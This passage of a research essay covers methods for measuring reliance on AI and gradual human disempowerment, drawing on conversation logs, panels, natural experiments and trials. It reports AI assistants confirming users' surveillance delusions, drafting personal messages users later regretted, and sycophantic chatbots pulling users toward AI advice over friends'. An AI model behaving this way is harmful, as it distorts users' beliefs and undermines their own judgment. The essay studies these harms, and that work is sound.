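observed slope = true slope × (variance of real use ÷ variance of reported use).

Suppose that each extra hour of AI use a week lowers someone's unaided writing score by 0.25 points, and that only 40% of the variance in reported hours reflects differences in actual use. The observed slope will be 0.40 × −0.25 = −0.10, so a difference of ten reported hours would predict a gap of one point, while a difference of ten actual hours would predict 2.5. The slope shrinks because many of the people who report the most hours overestimated, and their writing has suffered less than it would have if they had used AI that much. A bigger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias. To detect any effect, the study would need about 2.5 times as many people as one with exact records.

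Panels can make the problem worse. If real use at one wave has a correlation of 0.8 with real use at the next, most of the real variation cancels out when researchers calculate changes, but random errors don't. Only 12% of the variance in reported change would then be real, and the slope would shrink to −0.03. (Actual panels should do somewhat better, since a person who always overestimates by five hours makes no error in the change.)

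Systematic errors can also exaggerate an effect. If everyone reports half their true hours, the slope doubles to −0.50. If people who worry about AI overstate their use and underrate their abilities, survey data can show a link between use and ability where none exists.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Conversation records can also show what people hand over to an AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,499,397 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

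They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly convince this person that the land is degraded scrub, pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest, or draft a public comment that misstates their position. The definition covers outcomes in a given situation, so a lost skill counts only if it leads to one of these three outcomes.

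Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment:

| Potential | When it arises | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could lead the user to false beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or provides made-up information |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the AI | The user does this systematically |
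| Action distortion | The user hands value-laden decisions or actions to the AI | The user does this with many decisions in different areas of life |

They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a mental health crisis. Each of the seven scales had four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe).

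Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the remaining 110,233. The researchers then had models describe and group similar conversations so they could study common patterns without reading anyone's chats.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe cases of the other two kinds were even rarer. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

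About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, but less than 1% of those had such potential. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were under coordinated surveillance. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

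The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

To check Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the screening step removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on any of the three potentials.

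These checks are too small to confirm the figures for rare cases. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of milder conversations as severe, mistakes could account for the whole figure. Even if a random sample of 50 milder conversations contained no such mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%, and this sample wasn't random, because the researchers deliberately included more severe cases. The detailed patterns they found make it unlikely that most of the cases are mistakes, but the rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading them as precise.

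### User approval and the rise from 2024 to 2025

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. The share was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they seemed to have acted against their values, probably because many of those users had expressed regret. Satisfaction is therefore a poor warning sign, since people may like answers that mislead them. The ratings don't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

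To study trends, the researchers had to use these rated conversations because Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary ones long enough. They sampled more than 500,000 from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise may reflect a change in who gives feedback rather than in how people use AI. As models improve, fewer people have reason to complain about basic errors, and the remaining feedback contains a larger share of everything else. With invented numbers:

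| Conversations rated in one month | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about basic errors | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Other ordinary conversations | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| Conversations with moderate or severe potential | 300 | 300 |
| Share with moderate or severe potential | 3% | 6% |

The share doubles even though the number of these conversations hasn't increased. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility along with several others. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started using Claude. The rise also came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for months, so the releases can't fully explain it.

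A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of the rise, because the share also went up within those topics. The increase within those topics could still reflect a change in who gives feedback, since the people who rate conversations about relationships may have changed.

### The same people's conversations over several years

Researchers can remove this uncertainty by following the same people. Cheng and colleagues did this with 140,834 messages that their 52 participants sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among messages on personal matters, an AI rater separated requests for a verdict, a decision or a finished text ("oracle" use) from requests for options, considerations or help with a draft. The AI rater agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other.

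Within the same person, the odds that a personal message was an oracle request rose by 40% a year, with a 95% range of 20% to 63%. At that rate, oracle requests would grow from half of someone's personal messages to 58% after one year and 73% after three. The number of messages also roughly doubled each year. Oracle requests didn't rise significantly as a share of all messages, partly because people asked the AI to write personal messages for them less often.

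This is better evidence that people are changing than the trend in Claude's feedback, but it has its own bias. The researchers recruited people who regularly used AI for personal questions in 2026, so they missed anyone who asked a chatbot for life advice in 2023 and then gave it up. This probably makes the rise look steeper than it was among everyone who started. Of 932 people who began the screening survey, 139 qualified and 52 finished. The assistants also changed over those years, and people may ask for more verdicts because the verdicts have improved.

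### What one company's records leave out

Sharma and colleagues could not see how people used other assistants, and they rated each conversation separately. If Maya asks Claude to make 30 personal decisions for her in one long chat, and Nadia asks it to make the same 30 decisions in separate chats, Maya's conversation might be rated severe, while each of Nadia's would probably look harmless.

The transcripts also usually end before the person acts. Someone who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote will count as harmed only if they come back and say so in the same chat. Someone else may ask for a script and never use it. The transcripts also cover only Claude users, so the study can't show whether those users hold more false beliefs than people who take the same worries to a friend or a search engine.

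Several people may also share one account. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, 40% said they had shared their phones so that other teachers could use an AI chatbot. Several light users would then appear in a log as one heavier user. This could make comparisons between countries misleading if people share devices more in some of them.

### Website traffic and browsing panels

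Traffic estimates cover many companies and countries at once. The World Bank paper *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) used figures from the analytics firm Semrush on the 60 most visited AI tools. In April 2025, 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income, 4.7% in lower-middle-income and 0.7% in low-income countries.

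These figures also separate growth in the number of users from growth in use per person. ChatGPT's traffic rose by 113% in the year to April 2025. The number of users grew by 42% and visits per user by 50%, which together account for the rise (1.42 × 1.50 = 2.13). The average visit also lengthened from seven minutes to 15. A survey with only a yes-or-no question about ChatGPT use would have missed most of this growth.

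But website traffic misses much app use, as well as people who reach the same AI through other software. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* cites estimates that over 550 million people a month use ChatGPT's mobile app, while about 500 million devices visited its website in August 2025. If people switch from the website to the app, their use may seem to fall. Liu, Huang and Wang also warn that virtual private networks can hide which country a visitor is in, that coverage of China is weak, and that Semrush sometimes revises its past figures. Researchers studying trends should therefore download the whole series again at each update rather than add new months to old data.

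A browsing panel records individuals, including those who don't use AI. For Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, the researchers bought a month of browsing records from American adults who had installed a tracking app. They started with people who had answered a pilot survey in 2023:

| Stage | People left |
|---|---|
| Answered the pilot survey in November 2023 | 1,254 |
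| Still in the main survey panel in March 2025 | 1,206 |
| Still in the tracking panel | 1,102 |
| Agreed to let clients see their individual records | 992 |
| Active in the tracking panel during March 2025 | 900 |

The study lost 28% of these people, all of whom had already agreed to tracking. People who never agreed are a bigger concern because they may use AI differently, and weighting can't fully correct for that.

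Only 13% of the 900 visited an AI tool's website that month, while a third of American adults had told Pew Research Center in August 2024 that they had used a chatbot at some point. These figures are compatible because Pew's question wasn't limited to one month and the records left out apps and untracked devices. The more revealing figure is the 58% who made at least one search that produced an AI-written summary, which a survey could easily have missed. The records don't show whether people read or believed the summaries.

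Panels like this can also show what AI replaces. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compared the sites households visited around the time they used ChatGPT with the sites similar households without ChatGPT visited at the same time of day. ChatGPT users spent unusually little of that time on Wikipedia. This suggests that some people ask a chatbot instead of reading a source, though people who choose to use ChatGPT may also differ in other ways.

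### Donated histories and links to a panel

The most useful records for studying reliance are chat histories that researchers can match to the same person's survey answers and test scores. Researchers can get these histories through data donation, in which participants download their own history and share it. They store each participant's history, answers and scores under a random code, while a separate team keeps the list of names. The researchers can then calculate how much each person used AI before each test. *Examining the Association Between Internet Use and Perceived Stress in Adults* made a similar calculation with browsing records and monthly questionnaires, measuring internet use over both the two days and the 30 days before each questionnaire. Researchers need both periods for skill tests too, because the colonoscopy studies suggest that a loss of skill may depend on recent use.

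People who donate their chat histories differ from other users. Of the 2,884 people eligible to donate their ChatGPT histories, only 15% did so and then donated again for the follow-up by Sehgal and colleagues. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), users of the chatbot service Character.AI were more likely to donate if they were single, had used chatbots for longer or had disclosed more personal information to them. They were less likely to donate if they used the chatbots intensively or had higher well-being. The study included a statistical correction for these differences, but such corrections work only if the model of who donates is right.

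The privacy terms have to suit each country. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of their data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used that right to collect chat histories. Participants had to donate their conversations but could withhold their profile details and uploaded files. The GDPR also gives extra protection to data on health, religion and politics, which chats often contain, so researchers should ask for explicit consent. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan used ChatGPT's export feature. A program on their devices removed names and email addresses before they uploaded anything. Where people have no legal right to their data, a study that relies on such a feature could lose its source of records if the company withdraws the feature.

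Conversation records can identify people even after names are removed. An account of a divorce, for example, may identify its writer, and it contains private details about a spouse who never agreed to take part. In a country that punishes people for their politics or sexuality, a leak could put participants in danger. Cheng and colleagues therefore received only labels, times and totals, which participants could inspect before sharing. Google's Gemini model still had to process the text to produce the labels, and participants were told this. In countries that restrict sending personal data abroad, researchers may need to run the labeling model locally or on participants' devices.

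If a long study collects only labels, researchers can't tell whether the labels changed because people's behavior changed or because a different AI rated the conversations. The AI that rates conversations in 2027 will probably be obsolete by 2030, and its replacement may label the same message differently. Researchers could ask a small group of volunteers for permission to keep some conversations and have every new model rate them again, much as skill tests repeat old questions. Everyone else could share the same labels and totals in every country, so that differences in privacy law aren't mistaken for differences in use.

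Participants should also know that their records will be matched. Sehgal and colleagues' follow-up consent form didn't specifically mention linking people's new data to their earlier donated histories. A panel that lasts for years should name each link, ask for consent to it separately from the survey, and let people withdraw later. It should probably wait until the last wave to show people an analysis of their own chats. After Cheng and colleagues showed participants such an analysis, 19 of the 52 said they wanted to rely less on the AI's verdicts, which is good for them but would alter the trend the panel is trying to measure.

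Researchers can use logs from even a small group of donors to correct the results for other participants. If a comparison with the logs shows that 40% of the variance in reported use reflects real differences in use, researchers can divide the observed slope of −0.10 by 0.40 to get a corrected slope of −0.25. This works only if donors misjudge their use in the same way as non-donors. To check, researchers can ask people who won't donate their chats for something less private, such as their phone's weekly screen time for the assistant's app.

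## Experiments and natural experiments on what AI use causes

Even perfect records of who uses AI can't show how it affects them, because heavy users differ from light users in other ways. People often turn to chatbots because they are lonely, behind at school or short of time, and any of these can lower their wellbeing or test scores even if AI has no effect.

PISA tests each student only once, so it can't show that anyone's score fell. News reports often overlook this. For example, Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) introduced the PISA results with the words "Where the machine wrote the essay, scores fell".

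Students who use AI can score lower than those who don't because they were weaker students to begin with. Suppose AI has no effect on scores, and that 100 struggling students would each score 440 and 100 strong students would each score 540. Half of the struggling students and a fifth of the strong ones use AI daily. The daily users then average 469 and everyone else averages 502, a gap of 33 points.

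A randomised trial removes this problem because researchers choose at random who uses the AI. When a trial isn't possible, researchers look for a natural experiment, which is an event such as a ban or a rollout that changes some people's access for reasons unrelated to how they were doing.

### Difference-in-differences

The usual way to analyse a natural experiment is to compare changes rather than levels. Suppose that some school districts introduced AI in 2026 and others didn't:

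| Average score | 2025 | 2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts that introduced AI | 500 | 488 | −12 |
| Other districts | 500 | 496 | −4 |

Scores also fell by four points where schools didn't introduce AI, so something else must have lowered them. If it lowered scores by the same amount in the AI districts, the effect of AI is −12 − (−4) = −8 points. This calculation assumes that scores in both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, even if they started at different levels. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption.

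Nobody can observe how the AI districts would have done without AI, but researchers can check whether the two groups' scores followed similar trends before the AI districts adopted it. If the AI districts had averaged 506 in 2022 and the others 502, the AI districts would already have been losing four points relative to the others every three years. Had that trend continued, half of the −8 would have happened without AI. Similar earlier trends are reassuring, but they don't rule out another change that happened at the same time. For example, the AI districts may have paid for the AI by employing fewer teachers.

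Researchers therefore add other checks. They can pretend the rollout happened in 2023 and see whether the method finds an "effect" where there can't be one. They can drop one comparison district at a time to see whether a single unusual district produces the result. They can also test for an effect on an outcome that AI shouldn't influence, such as how fast students run.

Rollouts that reach different places at different times need extra care. Suppose that AI lowers scores by two points for every year of use and nothing else changes:

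| Average score | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, AI from the start of 2027 | 500 | 496 | 492 |
| South, AI from the start of 2029 | 500 | 500 | 496 |

Comparing North with South between 2026 and 2028 gives the correct effect, −4 points. But if researchers compare South's change from 2028 to 2030 with North's, the effect seems to be zero, because both fell by four points. North isn't a valid comparison by then, because its scores are still falling from its own use of AI. The standard regression for such data, two-way fixed effects, averages valid and invalid comparisons together and can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Newer methods compare each place only with places that haven't adopted AI yet, so they stop working once every place has.

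### What researchers learned from the spread of the internet

Facebook's opening to US colleges, in batches from 2004, is one of the clearest staggered rollouts. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the opening dates to a national survey of students' health and found that mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook reached a college. This estimate covers everyone at the college, including students who never joined but whose friends did. Trials that assign individuals to use a product or not usually miss these effects on non-users.

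*3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021) is a closer model for a cross-national study. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya combined maps of mobile internet coverage with Gallup interviews of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. On average, approval of the government fell in regions that gained coverage. Phone companies don't choose regions at random, so the researchers also used the frequency of lightning, which damages equipment and slows the building of networks. The fall occurred only in countries that didn't censor the internet, and it was larger where the government censored the traditional media. A study of a single country could therefore have found a large effect or none, depending on the country.

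In the 1990s, Germany's state telephone company wired parts of the East with an early type of fibre that later turned out to be incompatible with ordinary broadband. *Surfing alone?* (Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, 2014) compares households that could get broadband with households that couldn't because of this mistake. It found no evidence that broadband made people less sociable, and children with broadband did more social activities. The comparison is unusually credible because the engineers couldn't have known which neighbourhoods would become lonelier. However, it only tests the effect of fast internet, since many households without broadband could still go online slowly.

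In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) took the opposite approach and paid people to stop using Facebook. They recruited 2,743 users before the 2018 US midterm elections and asked how much they would have to be paid to give it up for four weeks. About 61% would accept $102 or less, and the researchers randomly chose some of these people to deactivate their accounts. Deactivation freed about an hour a day and raised their wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations. It also made them less politically polarised but less informed about the news.

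The deactivation trial and the college study found effects of nearly the same size, though they used different methods and measures and studied very different versions of Facebook. Both effects are small for an individual. Researchers studying AI should expect effects of about this size and recruit enough people to detect them.

### Estonia's rollout to schools

Estonia's AI Leap is the most ambitious national rollout with an evaluation. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the program covered all 154 Estonian upper secondary schools in its first year, with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11. From late January 2026, students could use an app based on ChatGPT that asks questions instead of giving answers. If a student requests an essay on Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for.

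When a programme launches nationally, researchers have no schools without it to use as a comparison. They could compare Estonia with its neighbours, but then anything else that changed in Estonia would look like an effect of the app. PISA wouldn't help much either. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *PISA 2025 Eesti tulemuste kokkuvõte* (2026) gives a baseline of 527 points in science, unchanged since 2022, but PISA tests 15-year-olds, most of whom haven't reached grade 10.

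The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are therefore running a randomised trial inside the programme. They will use students' chat logs and standardised tests, and track motivation, persistence and learning strategies. The study includes more than 9,000 students, according to TI-Hüpe (2026), the foundation that runs AI Leap. The foundation plans to publish interim results in the 2026–27 school year and final results in 2027–28. OpenAI supplies the technology behind the app and is helping to evaluate it, so it matters that the universities publish the results whatever they are.

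The trial can't compare students who use AI with students who don't. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, describes a survey that found 90% of upper secondary students had already used AI for learning by early 2024. A student without the app can also open ordinary ChatGPT. The trial can therefore show whether a chatbot that withholds answers is better for learning than whatever students would otherwise use. That is useful for schools to know, but it won't show how far AI in general has changed what students can do.

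Many students with access to the app don't use it. By May 2026, TI-Hüpe had invited 19,674 students, of whom 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705 (29%) used the app in a month. In a survey of 182 students, some complained that the app asked too many questions and that ordinary ChatGPT was better. Use also varied greatly by school. A participant in AI Leap's student programme interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools for Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), and found that people at some of the schools didn't know how to create an account.

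Researchers compare everyone offered the app with everyone not offered it, which is called an intention-to-treat analysis. Comparing users with non-users would reintroduce selection bias, because students choose whether to use the app. If 29% of students offered the app use it, and it raises their scores by ten points, the average gain among everyone offered it is 2.9 points. Dividing 2.9 by 0.29 recovers the ten points, provided that the offer doesn't affect the scores of students who don't use the app and that nobody uses it without an offer.

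OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a trial with over 300 college students that used the same kind of analysis. Students offered a version of ChatGPT designed for studying scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than those who used ordinary web resources, but there was no clear difference in neuroscience. The study sessions lasted about 40 minutes, so the trial tested exam preparation rather than long-term learning.

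The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026) describes a longer trial, which ran for eight weeks with 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Those tutored by Google's Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more in mathematics than the rest, and the students who were already strongest gained the most. AI tutoring can evidently teach people something, so it is harder to treat all AI use as a cause of lost skill.

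Students who join Estonia's AI Leap in its later stages could have served as a comparison group for longer, but the programme is adding new tenth-graders and vocational schools in 2026–27, 38,000 students in all, before the main results are out. It won't expand to younger pupils until it has an impact study, its chief operations officer told Irish legislators (Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*). A government that can't supply every school at once could choose the order by lottery, which costs almost nothing and gives researchers a valid comparison until the last school joins.

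Companies often launch new features in stages, which creates natural experiments. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this delay in a difference-in-differences analysis and found that the tool changed how people wrote petitions but did not make the petitions more successful. Eleven weeks is too short to find out whether people who write with the tool for years can still argue a case without it.

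### Italy's ban, outages and limits on use

Italy's data protection authority created a natural experiment in removing access to AI when it blocked ChatGPT for four weeks from 31 March 2023. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the regulator acted over privacy and gave no warning, so neither the economy nor lobbying by affected workers explains the timing. Two research teams studied how the ban affected programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and their results disagree.

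Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), within three weeks and later replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed 88,022 programmers over a longer period in *Beyond Code* (2025).

| Analysis | Period compared | Comparison countries | Result during the ban |
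|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Two working days before and after | Austria, France | Software releases fell by about 50% among people affiliated with an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, later version | Four working days before and after | Austria, France, Spain | Less experienced programmers did more; experienced ones did slightly less routine work |
| Bonabi and colleagues | Eight weeks before, four weeks during and four after | France, Portugal | Output fell by 6.4% and use of new programming languages by 8.4% |

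The 50% figure is the weakest of these. On an average day only 2.4% of the programmers published a release, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated eight effects for those two days (four measures for each of two groups), and only the fall in releases was statistically significant. That fall had disappeared by the following days.

The other two analyses conflict over beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to do any work on GitHub in the first two days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they stopped losing time to its mistakes. Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT raised output most among beginners. Both could be true if beginners did well without it for a few days and then got stuck, but the teams also chose different countries and measured output differently. We can't learn much from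 either result about today's assistants, which make far fewer mistakes in code.

Bonabi and colleagues call the use of new languages "skill acquisition". A programmer who has ChatGPT write code in an unfamiliar language would count as having acquired a skill, even if they couldn't write any of it alone. The 8.4% fall may therefore show how much people relied on ChatGPT to work in languages they didn't know. The paper also reports that knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, rose by 9.6% when access returned. But as its equation is written, that figure compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it. Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so either something else changed or people were catching up on work they had put off.

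The ban was also easy to get around. Use of Tor, which hides a user's location, rose, and guides to avoiding the block circulated online. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, still worked. The estimates therefore describe the loss of one tool, and only for people who didn't find a way to keep it.

Outages are shorter but more frequent. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) found that stock trading declined during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some investors relied on it to make sense of news. Outages aren't always random, because unusually high demand can cause them, so researchers should compare each one with the same hour on similar days. People can also switch to a rival assistant, and as more of them have two or three available, an outage at one company will reveal less about how much they rely on AI.

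Limits on use are trickier natural experiments. Comparing people who reach a daily message cap with people who don't would mislead, because those who reach it are using AI heavily that day, perhaps to meet a deadline. An age limit works better because people can't choose when they were born. For example, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. Researchers could compare people a few months below 18 with people a few months above it, although teenagers who lie about their age would shrink the measured difference.

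Bans, outages and limits show what happens when people who are used to an AI suddenly lose it. This is good evidence about reliance, but not about what the same people could do if they had never started using AI, because they may have stopped practising or may be annoyed at losing it.

### Trials that last for weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested how flattery from a chatbot affects wellbeing. They recruited 1,400 American adults and analysed data from 1,364. They randomly assigned people to three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views, a challenging one that questioned them, a neutral one, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, with different instructions.

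People with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They didn't spend less time with others. They came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring the chatbot's advice over that of friends and family. The sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how well people felt others understood them.

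These results show that a chatbot's style matters, but they do not show whether using one is worse than using none. The researchers measured social satisfaction and the preference for AI advice in weekly surveys, but the no-AI group took only the first and last, so the neutral chatbot may have raised satisfaction, lowered it or done nothing. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose topics in which flattery could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

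Trials that include a group without a chatbot are surprisingly hard to find. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day by text or voice. Participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised less with other people. Since everyone had a chatbot, both changes could have come from the holidays or the season, as the paper acknowledges.

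That trial also shows how an analysis can undo the benefits of randomisation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that people assigned to voice ended up less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people assigned to text who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. Comparing people with equal use can mislead, because the version people get can affect how long they use it. Suppose that voice keeps even mildly lonely people talking for half an hour a day, while only very lonely people type for that long. Among people who spent half an hour a day, the voice group would then have been less lonely from the start. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this problem.

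*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot with a control group who played word games. Both groups did this for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The researchers found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. However, chatbot users reported more desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, which could mean that the chatbot encouraged them to be sociable or left them wanting real company.

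Together, the trials provide little evidence that a few weeks of using a chatbot makes the average adult much lonelier, or that chatbots cure loneliness. Small effects in either direction are still possible, as are large effects on a few people that an average would hide.

### From weeks to years

An effect seen after three weeks might later grow, level off or disappear. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the shift towards AI advice appeared early and then persisted, so it would be wrong to multiply it by 17 to predict the effect after a year. But participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks. Either pattern might not continue, since most of the harm that researchers saw among HomeNet's families in the first period had faded by the third survey.

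Skills pose a different difficulty because they may decline too slowly for a short trial to notice. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 95% standard, is roughly

n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. Suppose that heavy AI use lowers unaided writing by three points a year on a test with a standard deviation of 15:

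| Length of trial | Loss in points | Effect (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 0.23 | 0.015 | about 66,000 |
| One year | 3 | 0.20 | about 390 |
| Three years | 9 | 0.60 | about 44 |

Lengthening a trial therefore helps far more than adding participants, but it is hard to keep people in their assigned groups. If only 29% of those offered an AI use it, as in Estonia, and nobody else does, an effect of 0.20 among users becomes 0.058 across the group, and the one-year trial needs about 4,700 people per group. Estonia's 9,000 students, split in half, would almost be enough, but students at the same school resemble one another, which raises the number needed.

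Researchers can learn about long-term effects without controlling people's behaviour for years. They could give a random half of a panel a free 12-month subscription to a good assistant and then test both halves annually. Many people in the other half would use AI too, but if the free subscription changed habits, the groups would differ in how much practice they missed by relying on AI. The comparison would work best where subscriptions are expensive relative to income, which is also where the least evidence exists.

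### When nobody is left without AI

Long trials will soon run out of people who don't use AI. Students who hardly ever use chatbots for schoolwork were already a small minority in PISA 2025, and they are becoming less typical every year. Researchers will still be able to compare kinds of AI, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, however common AI becomes. But if every assistant weakens the same skill, comparing assistants will show no difference.

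AI use also affects non-users. Teachers may set easier homework for the whole class because they assume everyone uses AI, and colleagues read reports written by AI. Such effects on people outside the treated group are called spillovers. In the school example, scores in districts without AI fell by four points. If AI caused that fall too, because teachers everywhere set easier homework, its full effect in the AI districts was −12 points, and the estimate of −8 left out a third of it.

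Spillovers are a risk even in studies of spoken language. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) tracked words that ChatGPT favours and used other words with similar earlier trends to estimate how often people would have said them if ChatGPT had never come out. This method fails if ChatGPT also changed how often people say the comparison words, which the researchers call the most serious threat to their method. To limit the problem, they left out close synonyms and kept only words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do.

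Spillovers matter especially for gradual disempowerment. If AI weakens people's influence by changing what employers need or what voters read, it does so for everyone in a country, so a trial that assigns individuals to use AI or not will find no difference between the two groups. Only comparisons between larger units, such as towns, industries or countries, can detect such an effect, but they rely on much less certain assumptions.

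Researchers can recreate a group without AI by paying people to abstain. At the Facebook study's rate of $102 for four weeks, keeping one person off AI for five years would cost $6,630, and 1,000 people would cost $6.6 million. The real figure would probably be much higher, because people use AI to earn a living. Those who accept would also be the people who need AI least. And as AI spreads into search engines and office software, participants may not be able to avoid it.

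Abstention trials also measure what changes when people stop using AI, whereas people usually want to know how users would have fared had they never started. Suppose someone would have scored 70 on a writing test had they never used AI, but scores 61 after three years of heavy use and 64 after four weeks without it. Comparing 64 with 61 would suggest that AI use lowered their score by three points, when the true loss is nine. Testing people every few weeks during a longer break would show whether the other six points return with more practice.

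Partial abstention is more practical. Researchers could pay participants to give up AI for one kind of task, such as personal decisions or first drafts, and choose the task at random for each person. People could then keep their jobs, and researchers could compare those who gave up AI for a given task with everyone else. Researchers could repeat a four-week break every year to see whether people find it increasingly hard to manage without AI. They could also track how much payment people ask for, provided they adjust for improvements in the assistants.

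## Early signals of gradual disempowerment

Trials of individuals would not detect a loss of influence that affects a whole country, so researchers need to know which changes would come before it. The argument for gradual disempowerment is a good place to start, because each of its steps suggests something to measure.

### Why societies have served people

Societies serve people partly because people vote and shop, but Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on societies' need for people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and can afford it because somebody else pays for the buyer's work.

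States need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens. Culture has also depended on people, because ideas that ruined the communities that held them tended to disappear with those communities, which limited the harm an idea could do.

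If AI does the work, all these ties weaken. Workers lose wages and the power to strike. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and an automated police force may never refuse an order. Ideas can spread from one AI to another without benefiting anyone. Competition among companies and countries can drive all this even if no AI seeks power.

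Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to restrain another only shifts the burden to the other system. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes, so they would have less power over the state and it would have more over them. Systems can also corrupt one another, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence laws and public attitudes.

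Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than ever but have less and less say in what happens. The relative kind is harder to detect because incomes, crime rates and public services can all improve while people lose influence.

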